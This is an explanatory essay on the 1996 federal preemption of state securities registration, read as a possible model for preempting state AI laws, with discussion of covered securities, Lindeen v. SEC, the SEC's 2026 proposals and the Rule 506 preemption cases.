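# The 1996 federal preemption of state securities registration as a model for preempting state AI laws

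## State and federal securities regulation before 1996, and why Congress divided it

Before the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 (Public Law 104-290), a company selling shares to the public generally had to register the sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and again with a regulator in each state where it wanted buyers. The act ended the states' power to register most securities sold nationally, divided oversight of brokers and investment advisers between the federal government and the states, and let the states continue to pursue fraud. Congress now faces a similar choice about artificial intelligence. Several states have passed AI laws, and drafts in both chambers would override them. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would do so for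 three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also create a federal duty of care. Could a federal AI statute follow the 1996 pattern by displacing state rules while leaving state enforcement intact?

The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA 2025), whose members include state securities regulators, wrote to congressional leaders in December 2025 to oppose any federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. It warned of AI-powered investment scams and reported that most of the AI cases its US members had seen involved "AI washing", in which sellers falsely claim that their trading tools use AI. A law modeled on the 1996 act would not obviously stop states from bringing these cases, because AI washing is investor fraud and the act left states free to prosecute fraud. The letter does not mention the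 1996 act, although NASAA's members lost powers under it, so the comparison between the two fields rests mostly on the statutes themselves. The act is a precedent only as a legislative model and does not bind courts interpreting an AI law.

### Blue sky laws and merit review

Kansas passed the first modern securities law in 1911, and other states followed. Lawyers call these statutes blue sky laws, a name usually traced to promoters who had nothing but blue sky to sell. The laws work mainly through registration, also called qualification. Before a security goes on sale in a state, the issuer (the company or fund whose security it is) files documents and pays a fee, and the state regulator clears or refuses the sale.

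Congress began regulating securities 22 years later, with the Securities Act of 1933, which required federal registration of public offerings. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC. Neither act replaced the state laws. In *Reflections on Dual Regulation of Securities*, a 2000 essay hostile to the 1996 act, the law professor Manning Warren argues that Congress built the federal system largely to fill a gap, because a state's authority ended at its border and promoters could sell across it. He cites a Commerce Department study presented to Congress in 1933 and notes that Justice William Douglas, a former SEC chairman, took the same view.

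An issuer that wanted to sell nationwide thus had to satisfy both federal and state regulators, who looked for different things. The SEC (1997) described the difference in a report to Congress. Federal reviewers check disclosure. They select some registration statements for review, generally send comments within 30 days, and wait for the company to amend. The SEC then declares the statement effective if the company has disclosed everything material to an investor's decision. The SEC does not judge the quality of the investment, so a company may sell a very bad one as long as it makes those disclosures.

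Regulators in about 40 states also conducted merit review, in which they judged whether an offering was fair to investors and could refuse it if it was not. Warren gives the traditional test as "fair, just and equitable". The other states, like the SEC, required only disclosure.

In practice, merit review applied fairly specific rules. Suppose a young company wanted to sell shares to the public at $10, and its founders had bought theirs for $1 a few months earlier. Regulators call the founders' shares cheap stock, and merit states limited it. One common rule applied when a development-stage company had issued shares to its promoters for less than 85 percent of the public price, or $8.50 in this example. The promoters then had to put their shares in escrow or lower the offering price. Another rule required the promoters' equity to exceed 10 percent of the public offering, so founders raising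 $5 million needed a stake of more than $500,000. Some states also limited the offering price. Where the shares had no established market, a regulator might refuse any price above 25 times earnings, which would limit a company earning 30 cents a share to $7.50 and rule out the $10 offering. A federal reviewer would not have objected to any of these terms, so long as the prospectus, the document that describes the offering to buyers, disclosed what the founders had paid.

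According to Warren, state review under such rules ranged from little or none to intense scrutiny, and the SEC left a substantial number of filings unreviewed. The protection an investor got from the two systems together therefore depended on the state and the filing.

Most of the overlap came through a procedure called registration by coordination, in which a state processed an offering alongside the SEC. Critics such as Rutherford Campbell, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, called it duplicative. They had a point about disclosure, since an issuer had to send much the same material to every state in the offering and pay a fee in each. But merit review was harder to call duplicative, because no federal official did it. When Congress later spoke of ending duplication, it was also ending a form of protection that only the states provided.

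### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the supremacy clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law prevail when the two conflict, and it takes three forms.

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes the displacement into the statute, as the 1996 act does in barring state registration requirements for any "covered security", its term for the classes of security it exempts.
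- **Field preemption:** federal regulation of a subject is so complete that courts infer no room for state rules, as with the radiation safety of nuclear power plants.
- **Conflict preemption:** a state law falls because nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or because it obstructs the federal purpose; a state could not, for instance, demand a warning on a drug label that the federal regulator had forbidden.

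Express preemption gives Congress the most control over where the line falls, though judges still have to interpret the words.

A savings clause identifies the state powers that a federal statute leaves in place. Section 18 of the Securities Act of 1933 was a broad one, providing that the act took away none of a state securities regulator's authority "over any security or any person." That clause governed the relationship between federal and state securities regulation for 63 years. The 1996 act kept the section number but reversed the rule. The House Committee on Commerce's *Securities Amendments of 1996* (1996), the committee report on the bill, prints the old clause in brackets, marked for deletion, directly above a new section 18 headed "Exemption from State Regulation of Securities Offerings". The new section has its own, much narrower savings clause, which mainly covers fraud.

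Federal standards also differ in whether they are floors, which let states be stricter, or ceilings, which do not. The Center for American Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as an example of a floor, since states may exceed its national baseline. The 1996 legislation set a ceiling on capital and record-keeping requirements for brokers, barring states from imposing any that "differ from, or are in addition to" the federal ones. A statute can include both floors and ceilings, and which of the two a standard is often matters more to a state than how demanding it is.

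The Center for American Progress also distinguishes preemption from a moratorium, which suspends state authority temporarily and need not put any federal standard in its place. The 1996 act was preemption rather than a moratorium because it had no expiry date, and a federal registration system had already operated for six decades when the act ended state registration of exchange-listed shares and mutual funds.

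### From the 1995 hearings to the signing

Jack Fields, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Finance, introduced the first version of the bill in July 1995. His subcommittee held one day of hearings in October on a companion bill about mutual funds, then three days on Fields's bill in November and December. The witnesses included Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the SEC, and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Campbell also testified, as did Dee Harris, then the president of NASAA, and trade associations for the securities and mutual fund industries.

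The House Committee on Commerce concluded from this testimony that federal and state regulation still overlapped substantially, which tended to raise the cost of capital without giving investors or markets protection to match. Its other main finding was that technology had changed how companies raise money, so the rules needed to let information reach investors more easily. The committee illustrated the change with mutual funds. When Congress passed the Investment Company Act in 1940, 68 funds held about $400 million. By 1996 more than 5,500 funds held over $3 trillion, and nearly one American household in three owned fund shares. The bill's stated purpose was therefore to make the federal government, as a general rule, the "exclusive regulator of national offerings of securities" and to leave small, regional and intrastate offerings to the states.

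This evidence was respectable but thin. The committee's statement of the need for legislation relies on witness testimony and does not estimate what duplication cost issuers. The large sums that supporters quoted later do not supply that estimate. Thomas Bliley, the committee's chairman, told the House that investors would get back $850 million over ten years, but that money came from a cut in SEC fees unrelated to preemption.

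The Congressional Budget Office gathered better numbers by contacting securities regulators in 27 states to estimate what the bill would cost state governments. It found that most states already exempted exchange-listed securities from their requirements; Warren counts about 46. For mutual funds, it found that only about a dozen states actively reviewed and commented on disclosure documents, with a few staff members in each. So for listed securities, Congress was largely writing into federal law an exemption that most states already had, as the House committee acknowledged. This weakens the claim that state merit regulators heavily burdened the biggest companies. It also means that Congress took less authority from the states in that part of the market than the text of the act suggests.

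The committee also hoped that states would spend more time on customer complaints and brokers' sales practices if they no longer did a second review of mutual fund documents. But based on the same figures, so few people did these reviews that ending them would not free much time.

The bill passed with unusually little conflict. Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, recalled that he and Fields had started "on different planets", and that in March 1996 they spent two hours in Fields's office going through the issues one by one. Their agreement became the core of the bill. The subcommittee approved it on 7 March by 25 votes to 0. Levitt sent the SEC's endorsement on 14 May, and the full committee approved the bill by voice vote the next day. The House passed it on 19 June by 407 votes to 8 (Voteview, *104th Congress > House > Vote 1115*). After negotiations with the Senate,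 the House accepted the final text on 28 September without a recorded vote.

Warren complains that Congress did all this "with virtually no debate and no widespread public support". The charge is fair for the last evening on the House floor, when the proceedings in the Congressional Record (1996) consist largely of members thanking one another and saying goodbye to Fields, who was retiring. It is less fair to the committee stage, where the states' own association had testified. Warren's deeper objection is to the premise, since he holds that neither level of regulation had impeded capital formation and that the two together had built the confidence on which American markets depend. The hearings did not really settle that point, because nobody has measured either the cost of the regulation or benefits such as confidence, which makes them hard to compare. Warren also thinks the act exceeded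 Congress's constitutional power over commerce.

### The conferees' rule

A conference committee, made up of members of both chambers, reconciled the House and Senate versions of the bill and produced the final text. Democrats and Republicans from each chamber signed its statement, which described dual regulation as "in many instances" redundant, costly and ineffective. The statement said the conferees had allocated responsibility according to the nature of the offering. They called mutual funds and certain private placements (sales of securities outside a public offering) "inherently national in nature" and made them the responsibility of the federal government alone. Smaller, regional and intrastate offerings stayed under state regulation.

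The principle makes sense for a mutual fund, which sells the same share in every state. If one state demands a change to the terms or the prospectus, buyers elsewhere are likely to be affected. The principle fits some private placements less well, since these can be a local company's sale to a handful of investors. The conferees listed in the act the classes of security that count as national, rather than leaving courts to decide case by case, so an issuer can usually tell in advance which regulator it faces.

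The conferees divided regulatory powers as well as offerings. Even for a purely national offering, a state could still enforce its antifraud law against a broker who churned accounts (traded excessively to earn commissions) or misled customers, but it could not use that law to review offering documents indirectly. An AI statute on the same model would need to define both which systems or companies count as national and which powers states keep over them. If it defined only the first, states would have nothing to enforce against the largest companies.

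President Clinton signed the act on 11 October 1996. His *Statement on Signing the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996* (Clinton, 1996) described the division between state and federal regulation in terms close to those below.

| Subject | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| Offerings | Sole regulator of national offerings | Regulate smaller, regional and intrastate offerings |
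| Brokers | Sets capital and record-keeping rules | License brokers and police sales practices |
| Investment advisers | Supervises large advisers | Supervise small advisers |
| Fraud | Enforces federal antifraud law | Enforce state antifraud law, including in national offerings |

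## Covered securities: how the act ended state registration of national offerings

Section 18 of the Securities Act (15 U.S.C. 77r) puts into law the principle that the federal government alone regulates national offerings. Subsection (a) bars three kinds of state regulation of a "covered security", and subsection (b) lists the classes of security that count. An offering outside those classes remains subject to state registration, however large it is and however many states it reaches. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* contains the current text and notes on each amendment, which show how Congress has changed which securities are covered since 1996.

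### The three prohibitions

The prohibitions apply to state statutes, rules, orders and other administrative action, and to those of cities and counties. For a covered security, a state may not:

- require registration or qualification of the security or of transactions in it;
- prohibit, limit or impose conditions on the use of the issuer's offering documents, or of the proxy statements, shareholder reports and similar documents that it must file with federal regulators;
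- prohibit, limit or impose conditions on the sale because of the merits of the offering or the issuer.

The ban on state registration requirements extends to a security that will become covered when the transaction is complete. This matters to a company going public, because its shares usually start trading on the exchange only once the offering goes ahead.

States could easily have gotten around a ban on registration alone. Suppose again that a company's founders paid $1 a share and it now wants $10 from the public. A state might still have ordered the company to print a warning about the founders' price on the cover of its prospectus, or outlawed the sale of any new company's shares until the founders put theirs in escrow. The act's ban on restricting documents prevents the order, and its ban on merit conditions prevents the escrow law.

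All three prohibitions apply whether the state acts "directly or indirectly". The House Committee on Commerce said it included indirect action to stop regulators from using their remaining powers to rebuild the old system. For example, it said a state could not use its fraud law or its rules on brokers' sales practices to block a prospectus for lacking a disclosure the state considers necessary. But the committee accepted that a state could bring a fraud case over a prospectus containing fraudulent financial data and might win an order restricting its use. So a state may act against a particular deception but may not set general disclosure requirements. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a regulator who finds a risk warning too brief could either call it deceptive or say it lacks a necessary disclosure.

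The act makes one exception for the state in which the issuer is incorporated, because that state's corporate law largely governs shareholder meetings and votes. The state may still regulate the company's proxy statements (the documents that ask shareholders for their votes), its reports to shareholders and its other required disclosures. The House committee's bill lacked this exception, but the enacted text, the U.S. Congress' *National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996* (1996), includes it. Under this narrow exception, Delaware may apply its corporate law to the proxy statement of a Delaware company listed in New York, but it may not make the company register its shares, judge whether they are a fair investment, or dictate the contents of the prospectus.

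### Which securities are covered, and who regulates them instead

The 1996 act ended state registration for securities listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq's National Market. It also let the SEC add any other national exchange whose listing standards were "substantially similar", because the House committee did not want to put regional exchanges at a competitive disadvantage. A listed company's other securities also qualify if they rank equal to or above its listed ones, so a company with listed shares can sell bonds without registering them in any state.

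The SEC reviews the disclosure for these offerings, and the exchange applies listing standards that go well beyond disclosure. In a letter to the SEC, NASAA (2026) finds many of the same protections in those standards as in state merit rules. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require most of a company's directors to be independent, as NASAA's guidelines for real estate trusts do. Exchanges also protect shareholders' voting rights and restrict deals with insiders, and the SEC approves their rules. Buyers of listed shares lost state merit review where they had it, but they kept a private version under federal supervision. The model state securities law of 1956 had already exempted listed securities, and NASAA attributes such exemptions to the exchanges' protections.

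**Registered investment companies** are mainly mutual funds. They must register with the SEC under both the Securities Act and the Investment Company Act of 1940. The 1940 act also regulates how funds operate. It requires at least 40 percent of a fund's directors to be independent, restricts transactions with affiliates, and limits borrowing. SEC rules require a chief compliance officer who reports to the board. The House committee also gave some weight to private oversight. The National Association of Securities Dealers, then the brokers' self-regulatory body, reviewed sales material for about 90 percent of the industry.

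When Congress ended state registration in these two markets, investors in both already had substantive federal protection, or private protection that the SEC supervised. Both markets are also very large. According to NASAA's letter, the US stock market was worth $68.2 trillion in 2025, and registered investment companies had net assets of $45.1 trillion.

**Sales to qualified purchasers.** Congress told the SEC to define "qualified purchaser" by rule and let it use different definitions for different kinds of security, "consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors". The House committee expected the definition to cover investors sophisticated enough to protect themselves, whose own judgment would largely replace state review. It also expected the definition to cover buyers of mortgage-backed and similar securities, which special-purpose entities often issue without listing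 them. The committee asked the SEC to act promptly, but the SEC did not adopt its first definition until 2015, so the class was empty for more than 18 years.

**Certain exempt transactions.** Federal law exempts many transactions from SEC registration, and the act stops states from requiring registration for some of them. The most common are ordinary resales from one investor to another, which are covered if the company files regular reports with the SEC that give the buyer current information. A broker's execution of a customer's unsolicited order is covered even without those reports. The act also covers various securities that are federally exempt by their nature, including municipal bonds, although a bond issuer's own state may still require registration. States may also still require registration for securities of nonprofit bodies and purely intrastate offerings. They may not require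 it for private placements under the SEC's Rule 506, even though no federal official reviews those offerings.

### Three issuers before and after the act

Three hypothetical issuers raise money both before and after 1996. An Ohio toolmaker sells shares to the public in every state and lists them on the New York Stock Exchange. A mutual fund also sells shares nationwide. A Montana brewery sells shares only to Montana residents and relies on the federal exemption for intrastate offerings.

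| Issuer | Whom it had to satisfy before the act | Whom it has to satisfy after the act |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | The SEC, the exchange, and the few states that did not exempt listed shares | The SEC and the exchange |
| Mutual fund | The SEC, and the regulator in each state that required registration | The SEC; states may require only copies of federal filings and a fee |
| Brewery | Montana's regulator, unless a state exemption applied | The same |

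State and federal fraud laws apply to all three before and after the act. The toolmaker saves little, since few states had made it register. The fund saves more, since it no longer needs clearance from any state. The brewery gains nothing, as Congress intended. Campbell, in *The Case for Federal Pre-Emption of State Blue Sky Laws*, objects that the act gave the least help to the companies that needed it most. He points out that offering costs of $100,000 take 1 percent of a $10 million offering but all of a $100,000 one. He would end state registration altogether and leave states to enforce their fraud laws.

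If the toolmaker registers with the SEC but does not list its shares, they are not covered securities, and every state where it sells them may review the offering alongside the SEC. The House committee's bill would have exempted many such companies from state review by adding a class for federally registered offerings by issuers with more than $10 million in assets and two years of audited accounts. The committee excluded several kinds of offering that it called a "disproportionate source of fraudulent practices", among them penny stocks, partnerships and direct participation programs, which are pooled investments in assets such as real estate. The final act omitted the committee's proposed class, so unlisted registered offerings stayed subject to both SEC and state review. The SEC is now trying to remove them from state review by rule.

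### How Congress has moved the line

Congress has amended the list of covered securities several times. The first substantive change, in 1998, slightly expanded state authority. Federal law exempts securities from registration when a company issues them in an exchange, such as a merger or a settlement, and a court or government agency has approved the terms as fair after a hearing. The 1996 act had covered these securities, and the amendment returned them to state jurisdiction.

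Later amendments have mostly expanded the category of covered securities. The 2012 Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act added securities sold through crowdfunding, in which a small company raises money from the public over the internet. Federal law limits how much the company may raise this way and how much each person may invest, and requires some disclosure. Congress attached a note that the change affected only registration, documentation and offering requirements and left the states' other enforcement powers alone. In 2015 Congress added certain private resales to accredited investors, a category defined mainly by wealth.

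In 2018 Congress rewrote the test for listed securities, deleting the names of the three markets and the requirement that other exchanges have substantially similar standards. A security now qualifies if it is listed on any national securities exchange and designated for trading in the national market system, the federally supervised network that links the exchanges. The new test is simpler and no longer favors the older exchanges by name, but it also no longer ties the loss of state review to a particular level of listing standards. Investors therefore depend more heavily on the SEC's judgment when it approves the rules of each exchange, of which NASAA counts 29.

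### Regulation A and *Lindeen v. SEC*

The SEC can also change which offerings are exempt from state registration, without action by Congress, by defining "qualified purchaser". It first did so for Regulation A, a 1936 exemption that lets smaller companies sell to the public with a shorter filing than full registration. SEC staff must still clear the filing before any sale. Two state regulators, Monica Lindeen of Montana and William Galvin of Massachusetts, challenged the definition in court. Henderson (2016) sets out the dispute in *Lindeen v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, her opinion for a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington.

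Companies had rarely used Regulation A. In the JOBS Act, Congress told the SEC to revive it and ordered a study, which found that the cost of complying with state laws was part of the reason for its disuse. An earlier version of the bill would have preempted state registration for any Regulation A security sold through a broker, but Congress dropped that provision after some members objected that these offerings were risky and prone to fraud. The enacted version preempted state registration of the new offerings only if the securities were sold on a national exchange or to a qualified purchaser, as the SEC defined the term.

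The SEC created two tiers of offerings. Under the 2015 limits, a Tier 1 offering could raise up to $20 million and remained subject to state registration. A Tier 2 offering could raise up to $50 million under stricter federal conditions. The issuer had to provide audited accounts and file annual and semiannual reports, and non-accredited investors could invest no more than 10 percent of their annual income or net worth, whichever was greater. The SEC defined a qualified purchaser as "any person" to whom an issuer offers or sells securities in a Tier 2 offering, so every buyer qualified. The SEC (2015) called the result "limited preemption" in an order on Montana's request to delay the rule.

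The two regulators argued that a "qualified" purchaser must differ from purchasers in general, and that the SEC had made the word meaningless. Other federal securities rules tie the word to wealth or sophistication. A "qualified institutional buyer," for example, must generally own and invest at least $100 million in securities. The regulators also cited the 1996 House and Senate committee reports, which described qualified purchasers as investors who did not need state protection. In 2001 the SEC itself had proposed limiting qualified purchasers to accredited investors, such as individuals worth more than $1 million, but it never adopted that rule. The regulators added that people of modest means could now lose a tenth of their net worth in one of these offerings, and that the SEC did not require issuers to check whether buyers had stayed within the cap.

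The panel ruled for the SEC under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. A court applying the doctrine first asked whether Congress had settled the question in the statute. If Congress had not, the court accepted any reasonable reading by the agency.

Henderson concluded that Congress had not settled the question, relying on the words "as defined by the Commission by rule". When Congress tells an agency to define a term, she reasoned, it does not intend the dictionary definition to control. Congress had written wealth tests into other provisions and could have written one here. She acknowledged that both committees had sophisticated investors in mind, but held that their reports could not override the text. She also rejected the argument that the SEC had taken over Congress's power to preempt state law, because Congress had decided to exempt sales to qualified purchasers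 and the SEC had only determined who they were.

Henderson cited the safeguards in Tier 2 as evidence that the new definition was reasonable. The SEC had explained that audited accounts, continuing reports and the investment cap reduced the need for state review, and that Congress had asked it to revive Regulation A. NASAA, supporting the two regulators, objected that the SEC had almost no evidence on what either state review or its removal would cost. Henderson replied that so few companies had used the exemption that the data did not exist, and that the law did not require the SEC "to measure the immeasurable". The 2001 proposal did not help the regulators because it would have applied to every kind of security, while the new definition applied only within Tier 2.

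The decision is persuasive on the text, but it let the SEC do something the provision's drafters had not intended. The House committee had said the definition should rest on investor sophistication "in all cases". A legislator who wants to limit an agency's power to preempt state law, whether over securities or AI, would do better to put the limit in the statute than in a committee report.

### The SEC's 2026 proposals

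In 2026 the SEC proposed two more measures that would restrict the states. The narrower one, from August, would give cryptocurrency issuers two exemptions from registration and a safe harbor under which some digital assets would not count as securities (Randall 2026, *Atkins*). Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Leaves States, Platforms Guessing* described major questions about the limits the plan would put on states. By October, states and watchdog groups had asked the SEC to withdraw it, while the industry wanted permission to raise larger sums (Law360, *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*).

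The other proposal, of 19 May, would cover every offering registered with the SEC. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the SEC would define a qualified purchaser as anyone offered or sold securities in a registered offering. Listed securities are already covered, so the change would matter for unlisted ones. It would mainly benefit unlisted real estate investment trusts (REITs), which own property, and unlisted business development companies (BDCs), which mostly lend to small and mid-sized businesses. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Registered Offering Reform*, states could still bring fraud cases, require notice filings and charge fees, much as they do with mutual funds.

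Supporters of the change can point to a real inconsistency, since offerings with more federal oversight also face more state oversight. An issuer that completes full SEC registration but does not list must also register state by state, while one that sells privately under Rule 506 avoids both kinds of review. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, calls this an unlevel playing field. But the inconsistency does not show which rule is wrong, and Congress could also remove it by restoring some review of private placements.

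NASAA's letter opposes the proposal mainly because no federal protections would replace those the states provide. Many states require buyers of unlisted REITs and BDCs to have a minimum income or net worth, and limit how much of their savings they may invest. The SEC has no such rules for registered offerings, and NASAA quotes the agency as conceding that merit review may sometimes "offer investor protections distinct from" its own. These investments are also hard to sell. In 2026 several large funds capped withdrawals at 5 percent when investors asked to take out more. NASAA doubts that the SEC could keep up its existing reviews, since the agency lost about 18 percent of its staff in the last fiscal year and the division that reviews offerings lost 14 percent.

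The letter gives two cases in which a state caught what the SEC had missed. Between 2006 and 2014 the SEC registered several offerings by United Development Funding, a group of real estate funds, but Ohio's regulator refused to register them after finding "significant red flags" in the documents. NASAA reports that the group turned out to be running a Ponzi scheme, which took $960 million from some 30,000 investors, none of them in Ohio. Washington State rejected an offering by iCap, a real estate company, after concluding that iCap could not make the payments it promised, but the SEC let the offering go ahead. In February 2026 the state charged iCap with running a Ponzi scheme. These cases show that merit review can catch frauds that disclosure review misses, but because NASAA chose them, they do not show how often this happens or how many sound offerings the states turned away.

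Evidence on cost is no better. The SEC expects state registration to be burdensome but says it has no data to estimate the expense. NASAA cites figures from Ohio's regulator that put it at no more than 1 percent of the average offering by an unlisted REIT or BDC, and calls this trivial, though 1 percent of a $1 billion offering would be $10 million. Ohio compiled its figures from the issuers' own filings with the SEC, which weakens the SEC's claim that it has no data. In *Lindeen* the court excused the lack of numbers because hardly anyone had used Regulation A. Unlisted BDCs and REITs that sell to the public held about $416 billion at the end of 2025, so this market should be much easier to measure. In an August letter to the Senate Banking Committee, NASAA (2026) cited the SEC's plan as an example of a preemption proposal without enough evidence behind it.

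If the SEC adopts the definition, opponents could challenge it in court, where judges now defer less to agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The Court left earlier rulings on specific agency actions in place, so Tier 2 is probably safe, but NASAA argues that *Lindeen* offers little support for anything beyond it. The SEC could respond that the Court also recognized that Congress may expressly let an agency define a term, as section 18 does. The House committee had also intended the qualified purchaser class to include both registered and exempt offerings.

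Even so, the new definition looks harder to defend than the one for Tier 2. It would apply to all registered offerings and has no equivalent of the 10 percent cap that Henderson relied on. It is also broader than the class of unlisted offerings that the House committee proposed in 1996 and Congress left out. The committee's version would have kept state review of direct participation programs, a category in which NASAA includes unlisted REITs and BDCs.

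## Private placements: state review removed with no federal review in its place

Listed shares and mutual funds still had a federal regulator after the 1996 act removed state registration. But a company making a private placement under the SEC's Rule 506 can raise any amount of money from investors across the country without a state or federal official first reading its offering documents. This is the closest the act comes to preempting state law without a federal rule to replace it, although the SEC does set conditions on who may buy.

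### Who may buy and what they must be told

The Securities Act exempts an issuer's sales from federal registration if they involve no public offering. The act does not define "public offering," so for decades issuers had to work out from court decisions whether they qualified. In 1982 the SEC adopted Rule 506, part of a set of exemptions called Regulation D, as a safe harbor, meaning that an issuer that meets the rule's conditions can be sure the exemption applies.

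The conditions depend mainly on whether buyers are accredited investors. An individual qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, not counting a home, or with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 for a couple). The SEC's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business* for fiscal year 2025 estimates that 13 percent of the US population qualifies, most of them through household net worth. The dollar thresholds date from the 1980s and do not rise with inflation, so the group has grown.

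Since 2013 the rule has had two versions. Under one of them, Rule 506(b), an issuer may not advertise but may sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 others in any 90-day period. SEC staff guidance reproduced by the law firm Buchalter (2025) applies the limit of 35 across all of an issuer's offerings under the rule. Each non-accredited buyer must be able to judge the risks, alone or with an adviser, and the issuer must give them prescribed information, including financial statements. The rule requires no particular disclosure if every buyer is accredited.

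Under Rule 506(c), the issuer may advertise to anyone, but every buyer must be accredited and the issuer must take reasonable steps to verify that status. SEC staff clarified acceptable verification methods in March 2025, which should make Rule 506(c) much easier to use, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Publishes CD&I On Exempt Offerings; Accredited Investor Guidance*. Neither Rule 506(b) nor Rule 506(c) caps how much one person may invest, whereas Tier 2 of Regulation A does for people who are not accredited.

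The issuer sends the SEC a short notice called Form D within 15 days after the first sale. The form lists the company and its executives, the exemption claimed, the amount raised, and the number of investors. It contains no financial statements, and nobody approves it. An issuer that never files still keeps the exemption. According to the law firm Bressler (2025), issuers and their lawyers had long relied on the SEC not to pursue missing or late forms. The SEC brought some cases in December 2024, but Bressler expected most near-term enforcement to come from the states.

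States may ask for a copy of the form, a fee and the issuer's consent to be sued there, according to *Recent Case Law Sides with the States Against Federal Preemption* (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2007). Issuers normally submit these after the first sale too. Until December 2020, New York required a filing before closing, though lawyers disagreed about whether the act allowed this, according to Troutman Pepper (2020).

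### What the states lost

The act preempts state registration of securities sold under SEC rules that implement the private-offering exemption. An issuer that relies directly on the statutory exemption instead of Rule 506 gets no preemption. The House committee wanted to "facilitate private placement of securities" in a way consistent with investor protection, but it did not replace state review with federal review.

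Before the act, many states did not fully review these offerings. Most had adopted some form of the Uniform Limited Offering Exemption, a NASAA model that Campbell describes in his case for preemption. It excused a Rule 506 offering from state registration if the issuer met some additional conditions. For many issuers, the act removed those conditions rather than a full merit review. But one of the conditions barred issuers whose managers or promoters had a record of securities violations. The SEC had no such bar for Rule 506 until 2013, so for 17 years a convicted fraudster could use the exemption and no state could object on that ground.

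### When an issuer claims the exemption but breaks its terms

Because nobody checks these offerings in advance, a breach of Rule 506 is often discovered only after investors have lost money. They may then sue under state law, which typically lets the buyer of an illegally unregistered security recover the price without proving fraud. The seller responds that the act preempts the claim, and courts have disagreed about whether that defense works when the seller claimed the exemption but did not meet its conditions.

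In *Temple v. Gorman* (2002), some investors in eCampus.com, an online textbook seller, sued in federal court in Florida to get their money back under federal and Florida law. The company had raised $16.6 million in August 1999 from 112 investors, all of them accredited according to its Form D. The plaintiffs alleged that several buyers were not accredited, and that the company had not provided the information and audited accounts Rule 506 then required. The court's *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* rejected both claims. The federal claim came too late, because buyers have only a year from the violation to sue over an unregistered sale. The Florida claim was preempted "regardless of whether the private placement actually complied" with Rule 506. The judge reasoned that the company had sold the shares under the rule, and that Congress had wanted federal law alone to govern registration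 of national offerings. The case closed without a ruling on whether the buyers were accredited.

Five years later the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Kentucky and three other states, reached the opposite result in *Brown v. Earthboard Sports USA, Inc.* (2007). Earthboard made off-road skateboards in California. It filed for the Rule 506 exemption in 1999 and kept selling shares until about 2003. Its president, Hugh Jeffreys, had a previous fraud conviction. He told a financial adviser named Jeffrey Vaughn that a listed footwear company, VANS, was about to swap its shares, then worth about $12 each, one for one with Earthboard's. There was no such deal. Vaughn passed the tip to Clinton Brown, a businessman he hoped to win as a client, and Brown paid $840,000 for 140,000 shares.

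The trial court followed the *Temple* approach and dismissed Brown's claim under Kentucky's registration law. The Sixth Circuit reversed. Chief Judge Danny Boggs wrote that the act preempts state registration only for "covered securities", and that an offering must actually qualify for the federal exemption to count as one. Otherwise, he pointed out, an issuer could escape state registration law by adding boilerplate to its sales agreement or sending the SEC bogus documents. He thought the text was clear enough that the House report's broad statement of purpose could not change its meaning.

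The court also put the burden of proof on whoever claims preemption. The defendants showed that Earthboard had sold to fewer than 35 non-accredited investors, but they did not explain how sales to Brown in 2001 and 2002 belonged to an offering notified in 1999. They also did not show that the non-accredited buyers had received the required information or could judge the risks. The SEC had already sued Earthboard, alleging failures on both points. Brown had signed as an accredited investor, but he could still rely on the company's treatment of other buyers because the exemption depends on the whole offering. The appeals court held that whether Earthboard had complied with the rule was an open question and sent the case back.

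Brown had already won a judgment for his full $840,000 against Earthboard and Jeffreys, but the court thought they almost certainly could not pay. Kentucky's registration law mattered to Brown because it gave him a possible claim against Vaughn, who had solicited the sale.

Under the *Temple* rule, a state loses its registration power once an issuer claims the exemption, truthfully or not. The state can still enforce its fraud law, but it has to prove deception. Under the *Earthboard* rule, a state or an investor can also act, without proving that anyone lied, when an issuer breaks a condition of the exemption, such as the ban on advertising in a Rule 506(b) offering. This restores real power to the states, but mostly after the sale, since a state still cannot demand to see an offering beforehand. It also means that honest issuers who misjudge one buyer may face registration claims in every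 state where they sold. Regulation D limits this risk by excusing insignificant mistakes made in good faith. Vaughn tried to use that provision and failed because he had no evidence that Earthboard had tried to comply.

*Earthboard* is now the prevailing rule. Alabama's supreme court had rejected *Temple* in 2005, and several federal trial courts had followed it. The Minnesota Court of Appeals found preemption in 2007, but the state's supreme court reversed it in *Risdall v. Brown-Wilbert, Inc.* (2008). Jim Hamilton's blog (2009) called actual compliance the majority view. Its list of supporting cases includes one, *Pinnacle Communications*, that the Sixth Circuit had counted on the other side, but the trend is clear without it.

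In February 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the Northern District of California cited *Earthboard* in *Cress v. Nexo Capital Inc*, a dispute over a crypto token. He treated preemption as depending on whether the company's US sales met Rule 506(c). The order only settled which sales records the company had to hand over, so it is an example of a court applying *Earthboard* routinely rather than re-examining it. The US Supreme Court has not decided the question.

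### How much money the rule carries

The SEC staff report gives the amount raised under each exemption, with separate totals for companies and for pooled funds such as private equity, venture capital and hedge funds. The data appear to cover the 12 months to June 2025.

| Exemption | Raised by companies | Raised by pooled funds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 506(b), no advertising | $378 billion | $1.9 trillion |
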